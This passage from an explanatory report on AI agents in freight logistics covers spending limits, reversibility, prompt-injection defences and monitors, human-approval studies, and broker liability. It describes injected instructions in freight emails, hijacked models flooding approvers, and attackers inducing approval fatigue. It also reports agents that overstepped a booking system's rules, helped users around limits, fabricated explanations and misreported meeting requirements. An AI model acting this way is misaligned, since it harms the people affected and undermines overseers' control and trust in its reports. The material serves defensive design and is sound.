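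*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates the danger with a made-up procurement agent. The agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and nobody has reviewed its permissions since launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits those permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acted through a trusted agent.

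The guidance recommends separate "reader" and "actuator" roles, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a new authorisation check for every request. It also advises firms to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out much of what logistics companies want them for.

### Forty orders of $4,900

Suppose a firm lets software approve any purchase order up to $5,000. A model that places 40 orders of $4,900 passes the check 40 times and commits the firm to $196,000. This could happen without an attacker if the model split one big order into 40 deliveries, or repeated an order because a confirmation never arrived.

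Software can itself suggest splitting a transaction to stay under a limit. In an example from the business-software company Salesforce, an agent responds to a bank transfer that exceeds the limit by offering the customer three options, one of which is to split it into several transfers. This is fine if the limit exists only to keep single transfers small, but if it exists to limit losses, the agent is showing the customer how to get around it.

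A cumulative limit adds up recent orders as well. At time $t$, software approves a new order of value $v$ only if

$$v+\sum_{i:\; t-w<t_i\le t} v_i \;\le\; L$$

where $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the value and time of each earlier order, $w$ is the length of the window and $L$ is the limit. With a limit of $20,000 in any 24 hours, four orders of $4,900 pass and the fifth goes to a person. But four a day for ten days still makes 40 orders and $196,000, so the firm needs a monthly limit too.

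The sum has to include all spending from the same budget. A limit per supplier lets the model spend more by spreading its orders over ten suppliers, and a limit per agent lets two agents spend twice as much. Orders also have to count toward the sum from the moment they are requested, as with the three simultaneous transfers in the Dogwood example.

A limit on value misses cheap mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs. A limit on quantity catches some of these, such as an order of 14,400 bottles of shampoo for a customer who usually buys about 1,200. But a limit that is too tight blocks real surges in demand, as the spending cap did in the Beer Game.

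Rate limits restrict how often a model can act, and they should also cover requests for approval. If a reviewer approves one bad request in ten, and each decision is independent, 25 bad requests have a 93% chance of producing at least one approval. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a hijacked model that kept requesting approval. Human review alone failed, but allowing a fixed number of requests per task and automatically refusing the rest restored an upper limit on the damage. The simulated reviewer was a formula, so the result is better evidence for the arithmetic than for any particular number of requests.

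### Expiry times and duplicate orders

An approved action can go out of date before it is carried out, so each approval needs an expiry time, after which the proposal is checked again. How long an approval lasts depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. An approval based on an open-market price might last an hour, and one based on a contract rate might last a day.

Duplicates usually begin with a lost reply. The execution service sends a tender, but the connection drops before the service receives confirmation that the tender arrived. If it sends the tender again, the firm may end up with two trucks, but if it doesn't, the firm may have none. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that software attaches to each approved action. The receiving system stores the number with the result, and if the same number arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating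 the action.

The key has to be tied to the customer's request. If the model reads the same email twice and drafts the load twice, each draft gets its own key and both look like new orders. The software should therefore also check whether a load already exists for that email or order number.

Salesforce describes a related fault, in which a model calls the same action repeatedly because the condition that makes it available is still true. Salesforce's platform doesn't stop this automatically. One remedy is to have ordinary code set a flag after the action has run once. The flag doesn't help if the reply is lost, because the software then can't tell whether the action ran.

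### What can a firm take back?

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes how an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system in August 2026 to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. Cancelling its own bookings would not have restored the customer's place.

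The agencies' joint guidance advises firms to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table lists common logistics actions from easiest to hardest to reverse. The order is approximate because contracts differ.

| Action | What the firm can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a message or a load | Delete it | Nothing |
| Reserve stock or a dock slot | Release it | Another order went without |
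| Tender a load, before the carrier replies | Withdraw the offer | Lost time |
| Release a wave in the warehouse | Cancel it and put the goods back | Wasted labour |
| Send a customer an arrival time | Send a correction | Plans the customer made from the first message |
| Confirm a purchase order | Cancel whatever has not arrived | A contract dispute or a fee |
| Book a carrier that has accepted | Cancel the booking | A fee and an annoyed carrier |
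| Dispatch a truck | Redirect or recall it | Fuel, driver hours and a missed delivery |
| Release a payment | Ask for it back or deduct it from the next invoice | Possibly the whole loss |

Most entries in the middle column are compensating steps, new actions that offset an earlier one without erasing it. A firm can define in advance a compensating step for each step of a process. If software reserves stock, books a dock slot and then fails to find a truck, it releases the slot and then the stock. Compensating steps can fail like any other action, so they also need checks and idempotency keys.

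It helps to put the step that is hardest to reverse last, after everything that might fail, and to delay it. If software holds each approved payment until the evening, the firm can easily cancel it before then. Caps on value alone don't account for how hard an action is to reverse. Recovering $300 sent to a fraudster can be harder than cancelling a $20,000 purchase order that the supplier hasn't started on.

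### The decision packet

For any action that changes a shipment, the forum author proposes that software assemble a "decision packet" for a dispatcher or policy engine to approve. This table shows the packet's seven fields, filled in with invented details for the Dallas load.

| Field | Dallas example | What an auditor can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Create a load of 18 pallets to Atlanta at $1,850 | What the dispatcher approved |
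| Source records | The email, the contract, last month's three loads | What information the model had |
| Conflicts | Two different prices last month | Whether the dispatcher could see the ambiguity |
| Business rules | The rate must come from an active contract | Which rule allowed the booking |
| Validation results | Contract active, weight within the limit | Which checks ran and how they came out |
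| Approval level | Dispatcher | Whether the right kind of person approved it |
| Expiry | Monday, 5 p.m. | Whether the approval was still valid |

If the customer disputes the $1,850, the firm can show that two prices were on file and that the dispatcher had seen both. The list leaves out the approver's name, the time of approval and the command the TMS finally received, all of which an auditor would need.

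Asking a model afterwards why it acted is a poor substitute for a source record. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a shopping agent that put 72 eggs in a cart, which its owner paid for. When the owner demanded a reason, the agent suggested that it had misread a line on his shopping list. The list had no line for eggs, so the agent then said it had added them for no reason. Both answers were guesses. In a decision packet, the eggs would have had no source record, and a simple check could have rejected them before checkout.

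The packet records what went in, what came out and who agreed, but it doesn't show why a model chose one price over another either. The record is useful only if the model can't edit it, so the agencies' guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs.

### Keeping the steps out of the prompt

A booking has mandatory steps in a fixed order, such as confirming the rate, checking the customer's credit, getting approval and sending the tender. A workflow engine is conventional software that stores each case's progress and what may happen next. Listing the steps there is safer than listing them in the prompt and telling the model to follow them, because many models in SupChain-Bench stopped partway through a written procedure.

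Salesforce rebuilt Agentforce, its product for making agents, because the old version had a model choose every next step from the latest message. The same request could take different routes on different days, and agents sent people back to steps they had already finished. Even simple conversations needed at least three model calls. In the new version, generally available since February 2026, ordinary software runs a script of the steps and calls the model only where the script requires it.

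In the bank-transfer example, a variable called `validation_passed` starts as false. Code checks that the customer has given both accounts and a valid amount, compares the amount with the limit and looks up the balance. Until every check passes, the transfer tool doesn't appear in the model's list of tools, so the model can't call it even if a user tries to persuade it to. Once the tool appears, code fills in the accounts and the amount from stored values. A freight firm could hide its tender tool in the same way until the rate, the credit check and the approval are in place.

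The gate's reliability depends on the code around it. Salesforce warns designers never to let the model set the gate variable. In its product, code placed after the model's reply doesn't run if an action shows its result directly to the user, so a firm's final check would sometimes not run if placed there. Salesforce advises moving such code to the start of the next stage.

Salesforce is describing its own product and gives no error rates from before or after the change. Its criticism of the old version is more believable than its praise of the new one, since it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the old version's faults.

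Late trucks and other exceptions are harder to script than bookings because they have no clear end point. The forum author would have software use fixed thresholds to decide whether a shipment is late, and would let the model summarise the facts and suggest the next step from an approved list.

### Instructions hidden in freight documents

All these limits matter more when somebody is trying to misuse the model. Customers, carriers and drivers write much of a freight model's input, and any of their emails or PDFs could contain text meant to steer the model, which the sender can do without a password.

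*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, hostile data gets treated as a command. Programmers can prevent it completely because a database has separate channels for commands and data. A language model has one stream of tokens and predicts the next one from everything before it, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to ignore instructions in it, but David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C is also wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword them.

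The post therefore recommends limiting what a misled model can do. It repeats a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. A customer can ask for a pickup of their own goods but can't approve a carrier's invoice, so the model shouldn't have access to the invoice tool while it reads that customer's email. Even a convincing email then can't get an invoice approved. Failed tool calls are also worth logging, since attackers usually need several tries.

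### Permission from the user and the shipment

The forum author applies the same idea to each tool call. Software checks the call against the authenticated user, the shipment, the allowed action, the shipment's current state and the approval policy, none of which depends on what the model has written. For example, if a dispatcher opens a shipment, the software could grant permission to draft changes to that shipment for an hour. A request to pay an invoice for a different shipment would fail, whatever prompted it.

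Aljumaily and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, which ties each permission to the user's task. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated tasks containing injected instructions, using 156 attacks per model and defence.

| Defence | What the figure counts | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks the model obeyed | 67% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | Attacks the model obeyed | 65% | 55% |
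| Outside text marked, plus a detector | Attacks the model obeyed | 12% | 0% |
| Task-bound monitor | Attacks the monitor let through | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, and the monitor refused nearly all of these proposals. With the larger model, though, the detector did better than the monitor. The attacks in this test were fixed in advance, which makes detectors look better than they are. In earlier research that Aljumaily and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted to their target got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

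In their own simulation, detectors also fail completely against a persistent attacker. But the simulation assumes that such defences weaken with repeated attempts, and the larger model's results contradict that assumption. Both models are tiny and old by late 2026 standards.

The simulation is more useful for showing what the monitor can't stop. When the model obeyed every attack, some unauthorised action still succeeded in 23% of cases, though the researchers rated none of these actions severe. The successful attacks put false content into actions the user had permitted, such as a misleading report. In freight, this could be a customer update with the wrong arrival time. The monitor reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks only slightly, from 100% to 98%.

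The monitor's design strongly affected how many attacks it would stop. Of 33 working attack variants, a plain list of allowed tools would have let through 27, simple checks on the tools' inputs 18, careful input checks 6, and the task-bound monitor 1. Narrow tools without checks on their inputs are therefore a weak defence.

Another approach restricts where money and messages can go. *SPILLWAY* (2026) allows a destination only if the user named it, a fixed rule covers it, or it came from a typed field in a record, such as the account field of a payment. A bank account in the free text of an invoice doesn't qualify. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had an average success rate below 1%. But an email's sender is also a typed field, so a fraudster could make their own address an allowed destination by sending an email. A freight firm would do better to take bank details only from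 its own carrier records, and to make changing those records a separate, slower process.

### Separating instructions from data

The most thorough defences keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, build on one of these, a design called FIDES. Software labels every piece of data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and anything derived from both counts as untrusted:

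$$T \sqcup U = U$$

The planning model receives the user's request. When a tool returns a carrier's PDF, software stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a second, isolated model with a question such as "How many pallets?". If the planner opens the PDF itself, software treats everything it does from then on as untrusted and blocks any consequential action until a person approves it.

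Someone has to decide what to trust. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, notes that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. An authenticated address doesn't make the email's contents safe, since an honest customer may forward a malicious attachment.

If the labels and rules are right, hidden text can't trigger a consequential action without a person's approval. But it can still corrupt a value. For example, the isolated model might return 81 pallets where the PDF has 18, and the ordinary checks would have to catch the error.

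This protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Earlier designs of this type completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues report that one of them, CaMeL, solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Kolluri and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair, because the protected agent fails whenever it would need a person's approval, while the unprotected one acts without asking. Real agents often ask before consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues found that even a basic version of the design reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

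The agent Prudentia also sees the security rules and plans around them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no human help. Part of the reduction in approvals comes from asking a person to approve a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once and the agent does all ten. If the person overlooks a harmful instruction, the agent can act on it without asking again. The approval counts come from tests without attacks and assume that the person would say yes.

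This design is awkward for freight because it treats the user's request as trusted and everything else as suspect, and in freight the request is often an outsider's email. Prudentia needed no approvals on the WASP benchmark, but the agent there never has to read outside text to decide what to do next. A model that books loads from customers' emails has to do so for almost every job. The firm can have a dispatcher vouch for each email, which uses up much of the time the model saves, or let each authenticated customer trigger a short list of actions on their own shipments.

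## Do human approvers catch what the checks miss?

A dispatcher who has to vouch for every customer's email may start doing so without reading them. Most layered designs depend on a human approver because firms expect people to catch the errors that software can't. How well approvers do this depends on their job, how many cases reach them and how often they refuse when they should.

### Three jobs for people

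An approver decides on every action of a certain kind, such as a payment, before it happens. An escalation handler sees only the cases that a rule prevents software from approving. A supervisor watches overall results, such as wrong deliveries per thousand loads, and changes the limits when the results get worse, but doesn't decide individual cases.

| Role | Information | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
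| Approving each action | The exact command and the source of every value in it | Enough to compare the two every time | To refuse without a penalty |
| Handling escalated cases | The same, plus the reason for the escalation and the customer's history | Enough to phone or email somebody | To correct the proposal or demand more facts |
| Supervising overall results | Error rates, complaints and samples of executed actions | Regular hours away from the queue | To tighten limits or switch the model off |

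Approvers can lose the power to refuse in practice even when they formally keep it. If a firm judges its dispatchers by how many loads they book per hour, only refusals hurt their rating, so requiring their approval mainly gives the firm someone to blame.

### 464 decisions a day

In the earlier invented example, the checks sent 464 of 10,000 proposals to people. Of these, 170 were wrong, and another 30 wrong proposals passed the checks. If this is one day's work and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take 15.5 hours and occupy two people for nearly the whole day. Reviewing all 10,000 proposals by hand would take 333 hours and require about 42 people.

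If the reviewers stop 70% of the 170 wrong proposals, 51 go through. Together with the 30 that the checks missed, that makes 81 executed mistakes. In general, if $u$ errors pass the checks, $f$ errors reach the reviewers and the reviewers stop a share $r$ of them, the number of executed mistakes is

$$E = u + (1-r)f$$

Even perfect reviewers would miss the 30 wrong proposals that are executed automatically, because they never see them. A supervisor can find these errors, but only slowly. Checking a random sample of 200 automatically executed proposals would take nearly seven hours, and more than half the time the sample would contain no errors. Customer complaints would probably reveal more of the errors.

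The 70% is also invented, so the important question is what real reviewers achieve.

### When people overrule software

The best field evidence from supply chains predates language-model agents. It concerns people who could overrule conventional software, and many of them overruled it too often.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies where planners could change the software's forecasts. It compared the forecasts before and after any changes with actual demand. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

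*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version by the same four researchers, separates three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) from a retailer. The error in this table is the median gap between forecast and actual demand, as a percentage of demand.

| Planners' change | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
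| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they picked the right direction about half the time, and the typical error doubled. The manufacturers' upward changes look good on these measures, but the mean error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, presumably because some increases were far too large. The researchers blame optimism about sales.

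A later study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found less encouraging results for planners in general. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and there was little sign that planners were using relevant information the software lacked.

A randomised trial shows more clearly when people do have such information. A US car-parts retailer had a tool that picked underperforming products to remove from its shops, and its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months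 and covered more than 30,000 products. Some shops followed the buyers' overrides, and a random selection of others ignored them.

The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New products have no sales history for a tool to learn from, but the buyers could ask their contacts at suppliers what was selling.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a trial of a different kind of discretion at a spare parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into a stocking algorithm, which then calculated the stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The trial's web appendix lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Together, the two trials suggest that people should supply facts and leave the calculation to software,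 as a layered design has them do, but they don't prove it because they involved different decisions.

Warehouse workers sometimes depart from the software because its instructions are awkward to follow. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba departed from the prescribed packing for 5.8% of packages. Some packers had information the algorithm lacked (for example, that a coat would fold smaller). Others couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions exactly. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

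Alibaba then tried an algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a bigger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. A large experiment randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. With the new one, workers switched to a bigger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and packing the targeted packages took 4.5% less time. Frequent overrides can therefore be a sign that the software needs fixing.

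In these studies, discretion helped when people had outside knowledge about a specific case and hurt when they made small tweaks or acted on optimism. This pattern probably carries over to language models, since a dispatcher may know that a customer's dock is closed on Fridays, which a model can't learn from the email. The rates probably don't carry over, because the older tools produced a number or a box size without a justification, whereas a language model can produce a fluent one for a wrong proposal.

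### Approving almost everything

People who review agents' requests refuse far less often than those car-parts buyers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93% and describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

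In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, partway through a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results are better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

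Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic reviewer, itself a language model, which blocked 937 of them and missed 116. People caught 6 of those 116, or about 5%. If people and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16, so the commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

If freight reviewers did this badly, they would stop only 23 of the 170 wrong proposals, and 177 mistakes would go through instead of 81. There are reasons to expect them to do better. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. They also had no warning that this request was suspicious, whereas a check has flagged every proposal in the freight queue. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it wanted to replace most of these requests with its automatic reviewer.

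Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch the review off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A freight dispatcher annoyed by the approval queue might similarly get the escalation threshold raised.

Approval fatigue grows with volume, but automation bias can affect a fresh reviewer on the first case of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: following wrong advice and missing a problem that the software didn't flag. A dispatcher might approve an incorrect quantity of 1,200 cases of shampoo because the screen shows it, or overlook an expired contract because no warning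 appeared.

Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce human reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. After that, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

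Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of it when experts did realistic versions of their own work, and stronger evidence among crowd workers with no stake in the task. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. These findings are mildly reassuring for logistics, because a dispatcher who knows the customers resembles these experts more than the crowd workers.

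### Checking without finding the error

Reviewers can also miss faults despite working hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that passed all the visible tests, and participants fixed 28 of these 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

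In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, so laziness doesn't explain the missed faults. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, but rerunning the example might not have. In five cases people produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it. In freight, a dispatcher might similarly open the contract and confirm that it is active, but never compare the quantity with the email.

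Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the fault, but two minutes per proposal still looks optimistic for anything complicated.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment on a task closer to freight paperwork. The 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Those who had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more errors than those who only had to flag it. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference.

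A layered design can easily create the same problem. An approved proposal goes straight to execution, while a corrected one has to go back through the checks, so finding a mistake makes more work for the reviewer. Letting the reviewer reject a proposal with one click and leave the repair to someone else could reduce this extra work.

### Losing the skill to judge

People who only approve may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge what they are approving. A new dispatcher who has never priced a load won't notice that $1,850 is too low. The car-parts buyers knew about new products because they talked to suppliers, and a buyer who spends the day clicking "approve" has less reason to talk to them.

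The worry that automation erodes people's skills is decades old, but there is still little evidence from language models. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, one of whom said their coding skills were getting rusty. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop forming their own diagnoses, but it draws partly on opinion pieces and surveys. Neither source measures how quickly working dispatchers would lose their skills. A firm could reduce the risk cheaply by having dispatchers handle some loads from start to finish without the model.

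### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Sending people fewer cases has the most support. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that the safest escalation rate is below 100% because reviewers tire. The freight example shows how this can happen. The stricter checks flag 190 of the 200 wrong proposals, but they lengthen the queue to 1,170 cases, or 39 hours of work. If reviewers still stop 70% of the flagged mistakes, executed mistakes fall from 81 to 67. If the longer queue pushes that share below about 63%, more mistakes are executed than with the looser checks.

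It also matters which cases people review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at flagging its own doubtful cases. A logistics firm could also choose cases by how much harm an error would cause. A doubtful dock-slot reservation is easy to release, so it could go through automatically, leaving reviewers more time for payments.

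Grouping small steps into one decision may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists alternatives to simple approve-or-reject prompts, including reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions. It also notes that attackers may try to cause approval fatigue.

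There is only limited evidence that showing approvers the source records helps them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology firm used it to judge an agent's finished work. They took 230 seconds instead of 271 to correctly identify a wrong answer. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. Their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

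The green ticks on that screen may have been part of the problem, because they appeared even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. For the shampoo order, it would probably be better for ordinary software to show the customer's words, "1,200 bottles", beside the proposed 1,200 cases, with no verdict from the model. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone, and comparing these two quantities would take a few seconds.

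Planting test errors is promising, mostly because it measures what share of wrong proposals reviewers stop, which the firm otherwise can't know. Anthropic's experiment shows how to do it safely, since it changed only the text that testers saw and approving the request ran nothing dangerous. A firm could plant 50 wrong proposals over a month and count how many its reviewers stop. If they stop 35, the estimated rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be from the high 50s to the low 80s.

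It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that increase. Participants also seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that planted errors would have to be frequent to keep people careful.

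Some experiments support asking people for a judgement before showing them the model's answer, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments, more often than correct advice fixed a wrong one (29).

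This remedy also takes time, so it suits single values better than whole bookings. A reviewer could read the email and type the number of cases before the screen shows the model's figure. Doing this for every field would mean entering the order by hand, which the firm wanted to avoid.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, watching for reviewers who stop asking for more information, and barring people from reviewing approvals they benefit from. These proposals don't come with test results, but the last would take little effort to adopt. For example, a salesperson who earns commission on every booked load shouldn't approve loads.

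## Who is answerable when an automated logistics decision causes harm?

A truck can crash even after a dispatcher has carefully reviewed the load, and a court may then have to decide who is answerable for choosing the carrier. In the United States, a recent Supreme Court case has made that question more pressing for freight brokers. A freight broker matches shippers with trucking companies and earns the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges.

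### A crash in Illinois

A truck carrying plastic pots through Illinois veered off course and hit a tractor-trailer that Shawn Montgomery had stopped at the side of the road. Montgomery lost a leg. The truck's driver worked for the carrier Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rules Freight Brokers Face State Negligent Hiring Claims* dates the crash to December 2017.

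Montgomery sued the driver, the carrier Caribe and the broker C.H. Robinson. Federal regulators had given Caribe a "conditional" safety rating, allegedly after finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson therefore knew, or should have known, that hiring Caribe was likely to cause a crash. Injured people also have a practical reason to sue the broker, because many carriers are small businesses that may be unable to pay large damages beyond their insurance (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

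Two lower courts held that federal law blocked the claim. A 1994 statute, which Congress extended to brokers a year later, stops states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking, but leaves them authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". On 14 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* that this exception covers negligent-hiring claims against brokers. The Court reasoned that care in choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so federal law does not preempt (override) the state claim. It sent the case back without deciding whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent.

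Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed but called the case close and stressed the limits of the ruling. He wrote that brokers should be able to defend themselves if they acted reasonably and used reputable carriers. The injured person also has to show proximate cause, a close enough link between the broker's choice of carrier and the crash. Kavanaugh conceded that brokers may face heavy legal and insurance costs even when they win.

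Under the ruling, a broker can face a suit over a load from Dallas to Atlanta but apparently not over one from Dallas to Houston, because a separate provision bars state regulation of brokers on trips within a single state and has no safety exception.

C.H. Robinson now uses AI agents, but the case was about a shipment in 2017, and the justices did not rule on AI.

### Ordinary care when software picks the carrier

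Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to document their vetting, set a reasonable policy for selecting carriers and ask carriers hard questions. Hanson Bridgett (2026) also urges brokers to revisit their selection processes immediately. Crowell & Moring doesn't discuss software that selects carriers, so applying its advice to such software is an inference, not settled law.

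Suppose three carriers offer to take the Dallas load to Atlanta. (The figures are invented.)

| Carrier | Price | Federal safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | Conditional |
| B | $1,620 | Satisfactory |
| C | $1,560 | None |

Software that compares only prices picks carrier A, which is $120 cheaper than B. If A's truck then injures somebody, the broker will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known about A's rating, because a program could have looked it up in less than a second. Unlike a busy dispatcher who overlooks a rating once, the software ignores ratings on every load, and somebody at the firm chose to build or buy it that way.

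A reasonable policy would probably have the validation layer escalate any carrier with a conditional rating. Carrier C has no rating and would pass that rule, so the policy would also need another check, such as crash and inspection history. Checking that the carrier has a federal registration may not be enough. Kavanaugh pointed out that federal regulators require little more than that from brokers, and treated this as a reason to allow state claims.

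A language model could help a broker check carriers by emailing them about their maintenance and summarising the replies. But the summary might leave out a carrier's admission that two trucks had failed inspection. The admission would still be in the broker's inbox, and a court could well decide that the broker should have known about it. Somebody or something therefore has to check the original replies.

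The decision packet described earlier would hold much of the evidence in such a case, but a broker would need a few more records.

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The carrier's rating and inspection history at the time of the tender | What the broker knew or should have known |
| The selection policy in force that day | Whether the broker had a reasonable policy |
| The other carriers available, and the reason for the choice | Whether safety counted or only price did |
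| The questions to the carrier and its full replies | Whether the broker asked, and noticed the answers |
| Every override, with a name and a reason | Whether people followed the policy |

These records can also hurt the broker. A log showing 400 escalated carriers and no refusals would suggest that the broker had a policy but didn't enforce it. Keeping no log is hardly safer, since the broker then can't show that it had a working policy. Detailed records may also matter for proximate cause. The link between A's rating and a crash is strong if the rating reflected poor brake maintenance and the truck crashed because its brakes failed, but weak if another driver ran a red light and hit the truck.

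### A chatbot's promise

Most automated mistakes in logistics cause financial loss rather than injury, and the resulting disputes are about a promise or an order. A firm might argue that its software made the promise, not the firm, but Air Canada lost when it made a similar argument.

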